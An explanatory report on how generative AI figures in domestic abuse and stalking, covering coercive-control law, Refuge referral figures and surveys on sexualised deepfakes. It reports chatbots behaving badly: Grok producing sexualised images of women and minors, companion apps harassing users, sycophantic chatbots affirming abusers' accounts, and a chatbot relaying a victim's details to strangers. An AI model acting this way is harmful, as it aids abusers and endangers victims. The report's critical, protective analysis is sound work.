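# Generative AI in technology-facilitated domestic abuse and stalking: the evidence on its use and on what limits it

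## Technology-facilitated abuse and what generative tools add to it

Technology-facilitated abuse is abuse, control or harassment through phones, online accounts, connected devices or software. Current and former partners commit much of it, usually alongside other kinds of abuse, and stalkers of all kinds use the same methods. Partner violence affects about one in four women who have ever had a partner, according to a World Health Organization estimate cited in *Same violence, different answer* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026), a study of how chatbots reply to women in controlling relationships.

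Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, generative tools have become part of the technology available to abusers, alongside phones and laptops. These programs produce new text, images, audio or video on request, and include chatbots and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Abusers could already do a great deal without them, so working out what they add requires knowing what was possible before.

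### Coercive control and stalking

Coercive control is a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation and rule-setting that takes away a partner's freedom. The sociologist Evan Stark did much to establish the idea in 2007, when he shifted the study of partner violence from counting assaults to examining the liberty victims lose. In *Track harass repeat attitudes around tech based coercive control* (2025), Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, uses "tech-based coercive control" for the part of this pattern carried out through digital technology.

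In England and Wales coercive control has been a crime since 2015. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*, the abuser must repeatedly or continuously control or coerce a partner, former partner or relative, must have a serious effect on that person, and must know or be in a position to know it. The effect is serious if the victim fears violence on at least two occasions, or if alarm and distress substantially disrupt the victim's daily life. Any one act may look innocent. Many couples share their locations, for example, but this becomes control when a victim who switches sharing off for an hour faces an evening of questions, and so stops switching it off. Police guidance says that in most relationships one person sometimes decides for both, but in an abusive one those decisions become rules, and breaking them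 has consequences.

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Stalking or Harassment* describes stalking as a pattern of "fixated, obsessive, unwanted and repeated" behaviour. Prosecutors need at least two incidents, which may differ in kind, but do not have to prove a motive. The statute's examples include following a person, monitoring their email and publishing material that purports to come from the victim. The wording of the last example predates generative tools but fits their output fairly well.

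Stalking and domestic abuse overlap heavily. The Crown Prosecution Service reported in *My stalker has been held to account* (2026) that 5,929 of the 7,168 stalking prosecutions in England and Wales in 2024–25 (83%) were also flagged as domestic abuse. Domestic abuse includes abuse by relatives as well as partners, and the count covers only stalkers whom police identified and prosecutors charged. Strangers using anonymous accounts are probably the most likely to be missing from it.

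Most stalking victims are stalked both in person and through technology, according to *The Use of Technology to Stalk* (2025), a set of training slides from the US Stalking Prevention, Awareness, and Resource Center (SPARC). SPARC also stresses that stalkers, not technology, cause stalking.

### What a partner has that a stranger lacks

A partner who knows the passcode or set up the phone may be able to read someone's messages without having to break in as a stranger would. Couples share cloud storage, bank accounts and a wifi router, and often one partner manages all of them. The eSafety Commissioner lists pressure to share passwords and refusal to share control of smart-home devices among the signs of abuse. Australia's Attorney-General's Department adds locking someone out of their own email, banking or wifi. Lyu and colleagues conclude from a decade of research that features designed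 for convenience serve surveillance when the abuser is a trusted intimate.

An abuser who loses access to the victim after a separation still knows where the victim works, when the children finish school, which friend has a spare room and the answers to security questions. The Crown Prosecution Service warns prosecutors that suspects use what they learned in the relationship to reach the victim, family and friends, and to choose what will hurt most.

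After years together, an abusive partner also has photographs, videos, voice messages and thousands of texts in the victim's own style. Before generative tools, the photographs were dangerous mainly if some of them were intimate. Now an ordinary holiday picture is enough for nudification, in which AI turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. A voice message is enough for voice cloning, which generates speech in a real person's voice from a recording. A stranger can collect some of this material from public profiles, but a partner has more of it, including private details that make a forgery convincing to people who know the victim.

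A prosecution that the Crown Prosecution Service described in 2026 shows that a former partner can monitor, harass and impersonate someone by older means. Prosecutors mention no AI in the case. After the woman, whom they call Lisa, ended a relationship of more than 20 years, the man contacted her hundreds of times a day and kept turning up at the house. He changed the passwords on many of her accounts. After she blocked him, he hijacked someone else's account to keep watching her, and he set up fake dating profiles in her name. He pleaded guilty, and the court sentenced him to two years and eight months in prison.

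### Surveillance

Much of the equipment used to watch a partner collects information rather than generating anything new. Bluetooth trackers report a position, stalkerware secretly passes on a phone's activity, and smart speakers, doorbells and cameras record. Nurse and Sugiura (2026), researchers in cybersecurity and cybercrime, point out that abusers' misuse of such devices predates the AI boom. Generative tools also need different safeguards. A device can alert someone that an unknown tracker is travelling with them, as Apple's do, and a chatbot can decline to help a stalker, but neither safeguard works against the other technology.

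A chatbot can take over the reading and planning that a search engine leaves to the user. People leave scattered public traces, such as posts, tagged photographs and a club's fixture list. A chatbot with web access can piece these together into a person's routine and then answer follow-up questions about that person. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a British study of chatbots and violence against women and girls, regards this person-specific synthesis as a particular danger where the chatbot is part of a social network and can search its users' posts. The study also stresses encouragement. Unlike a list of search results, a chatbot can tell a user that his ex treated him badly and that he deserves an explanation.

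Generative tools don't make private information easier to get. A chatbot cannot give an abuser access to a locked phone or locate someone who leaves no public trace. The abuser still needs a password, a tracker or a relative who will share information. The tools therefore probably help a stranger, or a former partner who has lost contact, more than someone who lives with the victim and can pick up their phone. This is an inference from how the tools work and has not been measured.

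### Harassing content

Harassing someone by message used to take the abuser time. Lisa's former partner had to run several false identities and write what each of them sent. A chatbot can do most of the writing and produce any number of variations on one insult, so that they seem to come from many people. Nurse and Sugiura list this kind of harassment at scale among the things AI makes possible.

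Some of the most damaging messages in an abusive relationship explain the abuse away. An example is "I only check your phone because I love you." Criminologists call such explanations techniques of neutralisation, after Gresham Sykes and David Matza, who described five of them in 1957, including denying that anyone was harmed and appealing to a higher loyalty. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) argue that the theory assumed abusers had to compose their own excuses, and that this no longer holds when a chatbot will write a fluent one on demand. They think this matters because such messages make victims doubt their own experience and discourage them from seeking help.

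This is a convincing argument about supply. But the experiments tested what chatbots will write, so they can't show whether a polished excuse works better on a victim than a clumsy one. An abuser who has been making excuses to the same person for ten years may not need much help from a chatbot.

The change is greater with images. To threaten someone with the release of intimate pictures, an abuser used to need such pictures or skill with editing software. Nudification requires neither, so the threat now works even against a victim who has never taken an intimate photograph. The result is a sexualised deepfake, a synthetic or altered sexual image or video of a real person made without consent. Creating one is a form of image-based sexual abuse, the wider term for making, sharing or threatening to share intimate images without consent, whether real or synthetic. These deepfakes take very little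 effort to make. Nurse and Sugiura recall that in January 2026 a few simple prompts were enough to get sexualised pictures of women and minors from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

The abuser still needs a way to reach the victim or an audience, and accounts and platforms remain the main constraint on both. The force of a threat still depends on who makes it. A fake nude from an unknown account is frightening, but it is worse when the sender has a key to the victim's house and their employer's phone number.

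### Impersonation and fabricated evidence

Posing as the victim is an old tactic. The US legal information site WomensLaw, in *What are some ways that an abuser might use technology for impersonation?* (2025), describes fake social media accounts, email addresses in the victim's name and false caller IDs. Abusers also place adverts that appear to come from the victim and invite strangers to call or come to the house, sometimes for sex.

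Generative tools can make impersonation more convincing, since people may believe a lie in a cloned voice or fake video that they would not believe in a typed message. In 2024, a fake recording of a school principal making racist and antisemitic remarks led to harassment of the principal and the school before anyone established that it was a deepfake. The tools can also automate conversations with strangers who reply to a fake profile, which a person previously had to conduct. A chatbot given the victim's name and personal details can answer any number of strangers at any hour, as happened in a US stalking case that McGlynn and colleagues describe.

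The impostor still needs a believable way to send the message, and friends can still call the victim to check. WomensLaw notes that investigators can in many cases prove who sent an email, and a better imitation of the victim doesn't change that.

Impersonation can also mislead police and courts. An abuser can create messages that seem to come from the victim's account, so that the victim appears to be the harasser, and then use them to file a police report or seek a protection order. WomensLaw warns that such false evidence can also cast doubt on what the victim alleges in court. The Crown Prosecution Service also includes spurious complaints to the authorities among stalkers' tactics. Neither organisation reports how often this happens, with or without AI.

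Screenshots have always been easy to fake. With generative tools, an abuser can also fake evidence that people have tended to trust, such as a voicemail in which the victim seems to make a threat, a photograph of damage that never happened, or months of messages in the victim's writing style. A former partner has old messages and recordings of the victim to model these on. Records outside the abuser's control are as reliable as before, and the Crown Prosecution Service already directs prosecutors to phone records and device logs in cases of coercive control. If the victim's phone never made the call, the log won't show one. But someone has to check these records, and a decision about a protection order or about who sees the children that weekend may be made before anyone does.

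Doubt about recordings can also hurt victims by making their genuine evidence easier to dismiss. Prosecutors encourage victims to save messages, take screenshots and record calls, because a pattern of stalking is hard to prove otherwise. Once everyone knows that software can fake a voice, an abuser confronted with a genuine recording can easily claim that it was made with AI.

### Doxxing

Doxxing is publishing someone's private or identifying details so that others can find or harass them. An abusive partner can do this quickly because they already know the victim's address and employer, and may know things the victim has told nobody else. The Crown Prosecution Service lists threats to publish private information, and disclosing a person's sexual orientation or HIV status, as examples of controlling behaviour. A generative tool can help word the post but adds almost nothing else to a partner's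 ability to doxx.

Generative AI adds more when the abuser no longer has current information about the victim. Suppose a woman leaves, changes her number and moves to another town. Stalking victims move often enough that the Home Office gives moving home as an example of a substantial effect on daily life. Her new life still leaves traces, such as a staff page at work or a neighbour's photograph of a street party. Searching for these by hand is slow and dull, and some abusers presumably give up. A chatbot or agent that searches and cross-references for them removes the tedium. It also helps stalkers who don't know the victim and start with little more than a username.

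Stalkers can also use a chatbot to publish a victim's personal information. In the US case above, the stalker gave a chatbot details of the victim's work, education and family so that it would pass them on to anyone who chatted with it.

A chatbot can still find only details that exist somewhere it can reach. If a refuge, a school and an employer all keep an address confidential, it is as safe from a chatbot as from a search engine, at least until one of them reveals it by mistake.

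### Four roles for a chatbot, and a thin literature

McGlynn and colleagues classify the ways chatbots contribute to violence against women and girls according to the chatbot's role. In *chatbot-driven* abuse, the chatbot starts the abuse, for instance when a companion app (a chatbot designed as a friend or lover) sends its user unwanted sexual messages. In *chatbot-enabled* abuse, a person commits the abuse after getting advice, material or encouragement from a chatbot. *Chatbot-simulated* abuse happens in roleplay, where the user and the chatbot write a scene of rape or child abuse together. *Chatbot-normalising* abuse makes violence seem ordinary, as when a chatbot agrees with a contemptuous remark about women or does not challenge it.

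For partner abuse and stalking, the main concern is chatbot-enabled abuse. Normalising is also relevant because of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user and affirm the user's account of events. When an abuser asks a chatbot to judge a quarrel, the abuser's account is the only one it has. McGlynn and colleagues expect their types to overlap in this way. Their scheme covers only chatbots and leaves out standalone voice generators and single-purpose nudification bots, so it excludes voicemails made with a cloned voice and many fake nudes.

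They prefer "enabled" to the usual "facilitated" because they think a chatbot that tailors its advice and encourages the user is no longer neutral technology that someone misuses. They call the result "markedly more dangerous" than technology-facilitated abuse as currently understood. Tailored advice and encouragement do distinguish a chatbot from a search engine, but "markedly" is harder to support. The five-month project drew on published tests, press reports and 15 interviews with experts. The team did not interview victims, because it could not do so safely in the time, and it had no comparison between abusers who used a chatbot and abusers who did not.

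The team also had very little earlier research to build on. They searched seven academic databases and the open web, finishing in January 2026, and found 2,345 studies that might be relevant. Nearly all were about something else, such as bias in training data, users who abuse chatbots, or chatbots that support victims. That left twelve academic studies, plus four reports from organisations such as UNESCO. Half of the twelve concerned a single companion chatbot, Replika. Nine used data from 2023 or earlier, five were peer reviewed, and only one explicitly treated its subject as violence against women.

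McGlynn and colleagues attribute this to "epistemic invisibility", meaning that researchers fail to recognise the harm as a harm. Their search terms may explain part of it. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT", "GenAI" and the names of companion apps, but not for "large language model" or "deepfake", so they could easily have missed computer science papers on large language models and most of the research on fake sexual images. More research has also appeared since their search closed, including both 2026 studies by Lyu and colleagues, which cite other new work such as a study of how abusers can enlist AI systems.

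The age of the data is a more serious weakness. All six studies of Replika, a companion app, rest on material from 2023 or before, and several are about the app sexually harassing its users. They have little bearing on a former partner in late 2026 who asks an agent with web access to find where someone has moved.

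## What domestic abuse services and helplines record

Domestic abuse charities often see new kinds of abuse before researchers have studied them, so their case records might fill some of the gap in the research. Many of the British figures come from Refuge, the UK's largest specialist domestic abuse charity, which set up a team for technology-facilitated and economic abuse in 2017. Referrals to that team rose by 62% in 2025. This figure covers every kind of technology, from hidden cameras to shared passwords, and there is no separate count for AI, although Refuge and the press have often mentioned the rise alongside AI.

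### How a case becomes a record

A victim first has to notice the abuse, realise that a service can help with it, and tell someone. A helpline worker, caseworker or police officer then has to recognise that technology is relevant to the case and decide whether to refer it to specialists. The person who opens the case file chooses its category.

Many cases never reach a service or helpline. More than 70% of American adults aged 18 to 35 who have experienced technology-facilitated abuse do not actively seek help, according to NORC's *Help-Seeking Services & Support for Technology-Facilitated Abuse*. Refuge's *Leading the way*, an announcement of a 2025 conference, includes a YouGov poll of 2,256 UK adults. Only 30% said they would report location tracking if it happened to them or someone they knew, compared with 58% for intimate images shared without consent. If people act as they said they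 would, services will hear about a larger share of image abuse than of tracking.

Refuge's technology team takes only the most complex cases, so its count leaves out the many victims whom other staff support. Emma Pickering, who heads the team, said in Forensic Focus' *Emma Pickering, Head Of Technology-Facilitated Abuse And Economic Empowerment, Refuge* that almost every victim the charity supports has experienced some technology-facilitated abuse. Staff could therefore refer far more cases than they do, and a small change in what they regard as complex could substantially change the team's total.

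Records of this kind measure demand for a service reasonably well but not how common the abuse is, and they contain only what the victim knows. A woman who receives a fake nude of herself can report it, but if she receives abusive messages, she can't tell whether her former partner wrote them or used a chatbot. She is also unlikely to learn that he asked a chatbot where she might have moved. Even a service that asked every caller about AI would probably count sexualised deepfakes fairly well but miss most chatbot-enabled abuse.

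### Refuge's referral figures

The team received 168 referrals in 2018 and 512 in 2024. Accounts of referrals since then differ, mainly because Refuge has given the same percentage for two different periods.

| Period | Referrals | Earlier period | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 512 | 168 in 2018 | 205% |
| January to September 2025 | no count given | same months of 2024 | 62% |
| All of 2025 | 829 | 512 in 2024 | 62% |
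| April 2025 to March 2026 | 967 | 542 in the previous 12 months | 78% |

In November 2025 Refuge reported a 62% rise in the first nine months of the year compared with the same months of 2024. In January 2026 it reported a rise of "more than 62%" for the whole year. It also described the last three months of 2025 as the team's busiest quarter on record but gave no percentage for them, so the 62% is not a figure for that quarter. The Independent's *Abuse involving smartwatches and rings rising at ‘alarming’ rate, charity warns* gives the count of 829, which is 61.9% more than 512 and so consistent with Refuge's percentage.

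A third version can't be right. It appears in *Technology-Facilitated Violence Against Women and Girls*, an interview for WAVE, a European network of women's organisations. In it, Refuge's training lead, Kiera Brodie, compares the first nine months of 2025 with all of 2024. A 62% rise on 512 referrals is already 829, which would leave none for the record quarter that followed.

Staff can refer the same person more than once, so those 829 referrals represent slightly fewer than 829 women. In an earlier set of Refuge data, 1,525 referrals represented 1,478 people.

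The figure for younger victims has also changed in the retelling. Refuge reported a 24% increase in referrals of victims under 30, and Pickering repeated this in March 2026, but The Independent reported that under-30s made up 24% of referrals. Refuge's own wording is safer. If the increase covers the same two years as the 62% overall rise, referrals of younger victims grew more slowly than the rest, and their share of the caseload fell by almost a quarter. Refuge presents the 24% increase as a sign of digital control in young people's relationships. It may well be, but young people don't seem to be driving the overall rise.

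The newest count, which Refuge released in July 2026, is harder to use as a measure of technology-facilitated abuse. Of the 967 people referred, 414 reported economic abuse, such as debts that a partner had forced on them, more than double the 198 of 542 the year before. Referrals without economic abuse rose 61%, from 344 to 553, so some of the jump from 62% to 78% reflects economic abuse. Many of the 414 had presumably suffered technology-facilitated abuse too, so 553 can't be taken as the number of technology cases.

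The last two rows of the table share nine months, so the difference between their totals, 829 and 967, implies that the team received 138 more referrals in the first quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2025. During the 2026 quarter, Grok's sexualised images were widely reported, and Refuge was running a series of webinars and a publicity campaign about smartwatches. The totals can't show which of these, if any, led to the extra referrals.

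### Why the totals rose

Refuge gives several explanations for the increase. The Independent reported its view that cheap, widespread wearable technology was driving it. In its December newsletter, Refuge (2025) attributed it to increasingly complex cases and the team's growing reputation, and in January Refuge (2026) added public awareness. The charity trained more than 2,800 people in 2025, including 1,737 police officers, and people trained in technology-facilitated abuse are presumably more likely to refer cases. Refuge's annual report, *Towards a Future without Domestic Abuse* (2025), also records that the National Domestic Abuse Helpline, which Refuge runs, introduced new call pathways for victims of economic and technology-facilitated abuse.

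A total number of referrals reveals little about AI, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a specialist team receives 500 referrals one year, 10 of which involve a generative tool, and 800 the next. Each of the following would produce the same headline, "referrals up 60%".

| What happened (invented numbers) | AI cases, year 1 | AI cases, year 2 | Rise in AI cases |
|---|---|---|---|
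| AI use grew in step with everything else | 10 | 16 | 60% |
| Trackers and cameras accounted for all the growth | 10 | 10 | none |
| Fake nudes spread quickly | 10 | 80 | 700% |

The abuse itself may not have grown, because the number of referrals also depends on the share of victims who tell the service and the share of those whom staff refer to the team. For example, if 25% of 10,000 victims tell the service and staff refer 20% of those, the team gets 500 referrals. If publicity raises the first share to 32% and training raises the second to 25%, the team gets 800 referrals from the same number of victims.

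Counting AI cases separately would help only after a while. Suppose 40 of the team's cases involve AI in each of two years. In the first year, nobody asks about AI and five victims mention it unprompted. In the second, the intake form includes a question about it and staff record 30 cases. The recorded count rises sixfold only because the form changed. To measure a trend, the service would have to ask everyone the same question for several years and publish the answers as a share of referrals.

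### A baseline from before ChatGPT

Real counts have moved in this way at another British charity, The Cyber Helpline. Storey and Pina (2025), in *Technology-Facilitated Intimate Partner Violence*, examined all 4,501 cases that the charity opened between March 2019 and March 2021. It helps victims of any online harm, including fraud by strangers. People usually start with its chatbot, which classifies the problem and offers a guide, and a human responder takes over if the guide doesn't solve the problem. The charity's chief executive then assigns the case a type from a list of 40.

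The helpline opened 663 cases in the first year and 3,838 in the second, when Britain was in and out of lockdown. Storey and Pina trace several spikes to causes that had little to do with abusers. A television programme featured the helpline in January 2020. In July 2020 a technical glitch gave many cases the same date. In January 2021 the helpline trained agencies that refer people to it, and referrals rose. A new filing system introduced in August 2020 also made later records more complete.

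Cases between partners or former partners rose from 88 to 464, but their share of the caseload fell from 13.3% to 12.1%. Storey and Pina conclude that the pandemic restrictions led to significantly more abuse. Some increase in abuse is plausible, since they cite rises of 50% to 70% in calls about partner violence in several countries. But the young helpline's entire caseload grew nearly sixfold in a year, most likely because more people had heard of it.

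The study is more useful as a baseline. Its data end 20 months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and none of its 14 types of abuse or 21 methods refers to AI. Cyberstalking was the most common type among the 554 partner cases, at 26%. Webcam blackmail, in which someone tricks the victim into a sexual act on camera and threatens to share the recording, was second at 24%. The abusers mostly used simple methods. They contacted the victim over social media in 31% of cases and from a fake profile in 25%. They impersonated the victim with a fake profile in 3% and doxxed the victim in 2.5%.

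Nudification ought to make a visible difference to webcam blackmail, so researchers repeating the study today could look for threats that involve no real recording.

Storey and Pina define an intimate partner broadly. About 41% of the relationships were brief, at least 45% had existed only online, and the records mention living together in only four cases. Extortion made up 79% of the cases from brief relationships but only 11% of those from longer ones. In longer relationships, unwanted contact was most common (69%), followed by unauthorised access to accounts or devices (15%). The figures for longer relationships are the better comparison for domestic abuse.

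### What Refuge's referrals involved

Madeleine Janickyj and Leonie Tanczer of University College London analysed the 1,525 Refuge referrals mentioned above. Their slides for the VISION research consortium, *Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, break the referrals down by type.

| Type of abuse | Share of referrals |
|---|---|
| Monitoring or controlling | 48.7% |
| Harassment | 31.0% |
| Economic | 10.1% |
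| Image-based | 5.9% |
| Other | 2.5% |
| Impersonation | 1.8% |

The referral data have no category for AI. The shares add up to 100%, so each referral seems to be counted under a single main type. A case in which a man tracked a woman's phone and also circulated a fake nude of her would probably appear only once. The referrals date from April 2019 to September 2023, according to the Mayor of London's *Tech-enabled violence against women and girls is a global emergency* (2026), a funding announcement that summarises the research. About 44 of those 54 months came before ChatGPT's launch.

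Sexualised deepfakes would mostly be recorded as image-based abuse and cloned voices as impersonation. The two categories total about 118 referrals in four and a half years. If generative tools had doubled both, total referrals would have risen by less than 8%. AI could therefore greatly increase the kinds of abuse it is best suited to and have little effect on Refuge's headline figure. These categories are also far too small to explain a 62% rise in that figure, unless they have grown enormously since 2023.

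The Mayor of London reports that only 5% of the most common group of victims in the data had sought help for technology-facilitated abuse before they came to Refuge, and 92% did not know what support they needed. About 54% of the abuse they experienced came through phones, calls and messages. People in that position are unlikely to volunteer which software an abuser used, even when they could find out.

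The same announcement describes a 207% increase in Refuge's referrals between 2018 and 2024 and lists AI-generated deepfakes among the kinds of abuse included, but it does not give the number of deepfake cases. Refuge's January 2026 release opens with a warning about AI and wearable technology, then describes the case of a woman called Mina, who left her smartwatch behind when she fled. Her abuser used the cloud accounts linked to the watch to trace her to her emergency accommodation, and Refuge does not mention any use of AI.

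### What practitioners report about AI

Practitioners report that AI abuse is growing. Pickering told Forensic Focus in March 2026 that over the past year or so Refuge had seen "a huge rise" in victims of deepfake abuse. She also described abusers using spoofing apps to impersonate victims. She gave no numbers for either. Her account deserves some weight, because she oversees a team that deals with these cases every day and victims can recognise and report a fake nude. But the total could still be small if the rise began from a handful of cases.

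Brodie, her colleague, is more worried about what people overlook when they focus on AI. She told WAVE that people discussing intimate images tend to go straight to deepfakes, and those discussing stalking tend to go straight to stalkerware, although much stalking happens through a compromised iCloud or email account. Those simpler methods can do just as much damage. She also said that some abusers had practised on AI companions before abusing a real partner. Intake forms are unlikely to record this, since the victim would have to know about it.

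Refuge (2026) warned in February that an abuser could use a cloned voice to pass a bank's telephone security check and move the victim's money, leaving the victim to prove that the instruction was fake. It called this an emerging risk and did not describe any client to whom it had happened. Its example was a BBC journalist who had used a cloned voice to get into bank accounts.

Jen Reed, head of policy at University College London's gender and technology research lab, gave evidence to the House of Lords' Domestic Abuse Act 2021 Committee on 21 May 2026, in *Domestic Abuse Act post-legislative scrutiny* (2026). She said that people in abusive relationships are using chatbots as relationship counsellors and asking whether a partner's behaviour is bad. She knew of instances in which someone had saved instructions in the chatbot's settings, without the victim's knowledge, so that it would answer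 that the behaviour wasn't bad or that the victim needed to be more understanding.

This would have been impossible before chatbots, and it depends on access that a partner has and a stranger lacks. It is very hard to count because it works only while the victim doesn't know about it. Reed did not say how many instances there had been. She works in research and policy and has no caseload of her own, and the transcript is uncorrected.

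Reed also told the peers about a woman in Northern Ireland whom she had met that week. When the woman went to the police to report technology-facilitated abuse, they arrested her and put her in a cell, because the man had doctored images to make her look like the abuser. WomensLaw and the Crown Prosecution Service warn about this kind of fabricated evidence and its consequences. Reed described the images as "all photoshopped, in essence, or similar technology", so it is unclear whether the man used a generative tool, and a caseworker would have to guess whether to record the case as involving AI.

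She said that most abusers use everyday technology, and most of her examples were more familiar, such as trackers sewn into children's clothes before a contact visit, cameras hidden in plug sockets, and a doorbell that lets an abuser watch who comes to the house.

Police records are little more detailed. The National Police Chiefs' Council counted at least 123,515 offences against women and girls with an online or technological element in the year to July 2023, according to the Mayor of London. Officers mark such cases with an "online flag". Reed told the Domestic Abuse Act 2021 Committee that the flag is in effect redundant, because nearly every case now leaves some digital trace, and that officers don't record which platform the abuser used.

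All these accounts come from Britain, and mostly from people who work for Refuge or with its data. Services in other countries, and helplines that deal only with intimate images, see different cases, so Refuge's caseload is a poor guide to theirs. Refuge may soon have better figures, since its priorities for 2026 include a typology of online abuse and annual reports on its work. If the typology distinguishes fake images from real ones and cloned voices from spoofed numbers, and caseworkers apply it to every referral, Refuge will be able to measure how much of the next rise in referrals involves AI that victims can detect.

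## What surveys and interviews with victims and perpetrators show

Surveys reach people who never contact a service, including many victims of image-based sexual abuse. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports a mid-2023 survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries. Of the respondents who had experienced this abuse, 31% had told nobody, and another 14% had told someone but had not reported it to the police, an online safety agency or a website. The most common response was to confront the perpetrator, which helpline records would not show.

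### The picture in 2023

The polling company YouGov recruited the sample, with quotas for age, gender and region. Of the respondents, 22.6% reported that someone had done at least one of five things to them since they turned 18.

| What someone had done | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Threatened to share a nude or sexual image of them | 14.5% |
| Photographed or filmed them without permission | 14.2% |
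| Shared an image without permission | 12.3% |
| Stolen an image from a device or account | 9.7% |
| Digitally altered their face or body to make a nude or sexual image | 8.0% |

The total ranged from 13.6% in Poland to 29.8% in Mexico. The UK was not among the ten countries.

About 33% of adults under 35 reported ever experiencing image-based sexual abuse, compared with 13.5% of those aged 65 and over. If the risk had stayed constant and people remembered everything, these lifetime figures would rise with age, because older people have had decades longer to experience abuse. The risk has probably grown since phones gained cameras. But older people may also have forgotten incidents or never thought of them as abuse, and a single survey can't separate these explanations.

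Almost half of the perpetrators were current or former partners. Women were more likely than men to name a current partner (24% compared with 15%), and twice as likely to say the perpetrator had also abused them in other ways.

The survey doesn't show how many of the 8.0% had fake nudes made by a partner, so halving that figure to get about 4% of adults isn't justified. The figure for partners covers all five kinds of abuse together, and people with several experiences answered the follow-up questions only about the one that had affected them most. Strangers may well be responsible for a larger share of the altered images than of the secret filming, since they can alter an image without being in the room. Men reported altered images more often than women did (9.4% against 6.6%). Umbach and colleagues connect this with sextortion, in which someone threatens to release intimate images, often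 for money, and strangers are the more likely perpetrators when money is the aim.

### Counting synthetic images

The 8.0% also includes people depicted in images made without AI. For example, someone whose face a classmate pasted onto a pornographic photograph in 2009 could answer yes if they had turned 18 by then.

*Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* (Lazard, Capdevila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 articles, mostly from psychology and the social sciences, and concluded that the prevalence of deepfake abuse was difficult to establish because researchers had combined deepfakes with photoshopped pictures and other image abuse. For example, a published claim that 6% of women in South Asian countries had experienced deepfake harassment included photoshopped pornography. A doctoral thesis asked about deepfakes by name but defined them broadly enough to include any superimposed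 image. Even with that definition, only three of its 126 participants said yes.

Survey estimates vary widely with the wording of the question. Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, cite an earlier survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Over 14% said that someone had created, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered sexual image of them, and about 8% said they had done this to someone else. Umbach and colleagues cite another study in which 1.2% said that someone had created "deepfake" sexual images of them. The first question also counted threats and images edited by other means, which probably explains much of the difference.

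Figures for teenagers are also inconsistent. *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) cites a US survey by the child safety organisation Thorn, in which 6% of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 had been victims of sexualised deepfakes. It also cites a survey of 13- to 17-year-olds in which 36.3% said someone had used AI to make sexual images of them. This sixfold gap between similar age groups probably comes mostly from how the researchers recruited and questioned people. ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking* (2026) describes a nationally representative survey of 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18, in which AI featured in more than a quarter of cases of image-based child sexual abuse. That figure doesn't measure how many teenagers were victims, and it covers perpetrators of every kind.

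Lazard and colleagues want researchers to ask about deepfakes separately from other altered images. This is sensible, but victims can only partly answer such a question. A woman who receives a nude picture she never posed for knows it is fake, but she can't tell which software produced it, while the person who made it can.

In the newest large survey of adults, a team led by Rebecca Umbach asked 7,231 people in Australia, the UK and the US whether they had, as adults, created, shared or threatened to share fake or digitally altered sexual images of another adult without permission. Hedrih (2026) reports the results in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*. Most of those who admitted doing so had used AI. They made up 3.2% of all respondents, while another 1.4% had used altered images made without AI and 0.5% were unsure whether AI was involved.

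The rate was 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US. The simple average of these is about 4.1%, so the overall rate of 3.2% is presumably weighted by population.

Rates this low are sensitive to careless answers. If 1% of the sample had ticked yes by mistake or as a joke, they would make up 72 of the roughly 230 people behind the 3.2% figure. Concealment has the opposite effect, because people have good reason not to admit to something that may be a crime.

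Current or former sexual partners were the most common targets, although Hedrih gives no percentage. This is better evidence on deepfakes between partners than the 2023 figure because it concerns synthetic images specifically. However, a sexual partner may be someone the perpetrator barely knew, and the question does not establish whether there was any other abuse.

*Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure for viewing. In its April 2025 survey of 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, 14% said they had viewed a sexual deepfake of someone they knew. One image sent to a group chat can have dozens of viewers, so the share of people who are victims could be much lower. The finding suggests that these images often circulate among people who know the victim, where a former partner can do the most damage.

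The questions about victims and perpetrators in all these surveys concern sexual pictures and video. A woman could truthfully answer no to all of them even if her former partner had cloned her voice to get into her bank account or used a chatbot to write two hundred messages to her.

### Why people make sexualised deepfakes

Flynn and colleagues interviewed ten perpetrators and fifteen victims in Australia in June 2024. A recruitment company found them among people who had agreed to hear about research projects. Eight of the perpetrators were men and eleven of the victims were women. The researchers accepted cases involving any digital tool or software, so some may not have involved generative AI.

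All ten perpetrators had both made and shared AI-generated images, and seven had also used real images to abuse people. They described making the AI-generated images as easy. One had searched for a website and uploaded a picture, and the site generated the image from it.

The interviewees gave four motives. Four victims described demands for money from people they had met online. Several perpetrators talked about curiosity, especially those over 35, who were impressed that the technology could do this. Victims and perpetrators both mentioned showing off to friends and wanting to hurt someone. Revenge came up only when the victim was a partner, a former partner or someone who had turned the perpetrator down.

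One man created profiles on three dating apps in the name of a former boyfriend who, he said, had cheated on him. He used AI software to turn ordinary photographs from the ex's Facebook page into sexual images, and he let people who contacted the profiles see them. The fake profiles themselves did not require AI, as Lisa's case showed.

Another man sent faked images of a former lover, who was also his employee, to WhatsApp groups at their workplace and to one that included her adult daughter. He needed software to make the images, but he also had to know about her life to choose that audience. He said he had been "out of control" with anger but also fully aware of the harm he might cause.

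The perpetrators excused their behaviour in several ways. The man with the dating profiles said his ex deserved it. The man who targeted his employee called his images "art". A third belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited pictures of a member's ex-girlfriend, and he said she had made herself fair game by posting on OnlyFans, a subscription site popular for sexual content. Others said it was a joke. Flynn and colleagues identify these excuses as examples of Sykes and Matza's techniques of neutralisation, and add that some perpetrators shifted blame onto the AI tools for making it so easy. There is no sign in these accounts that any perpetrator needed a chatbot to come up with an excuse.

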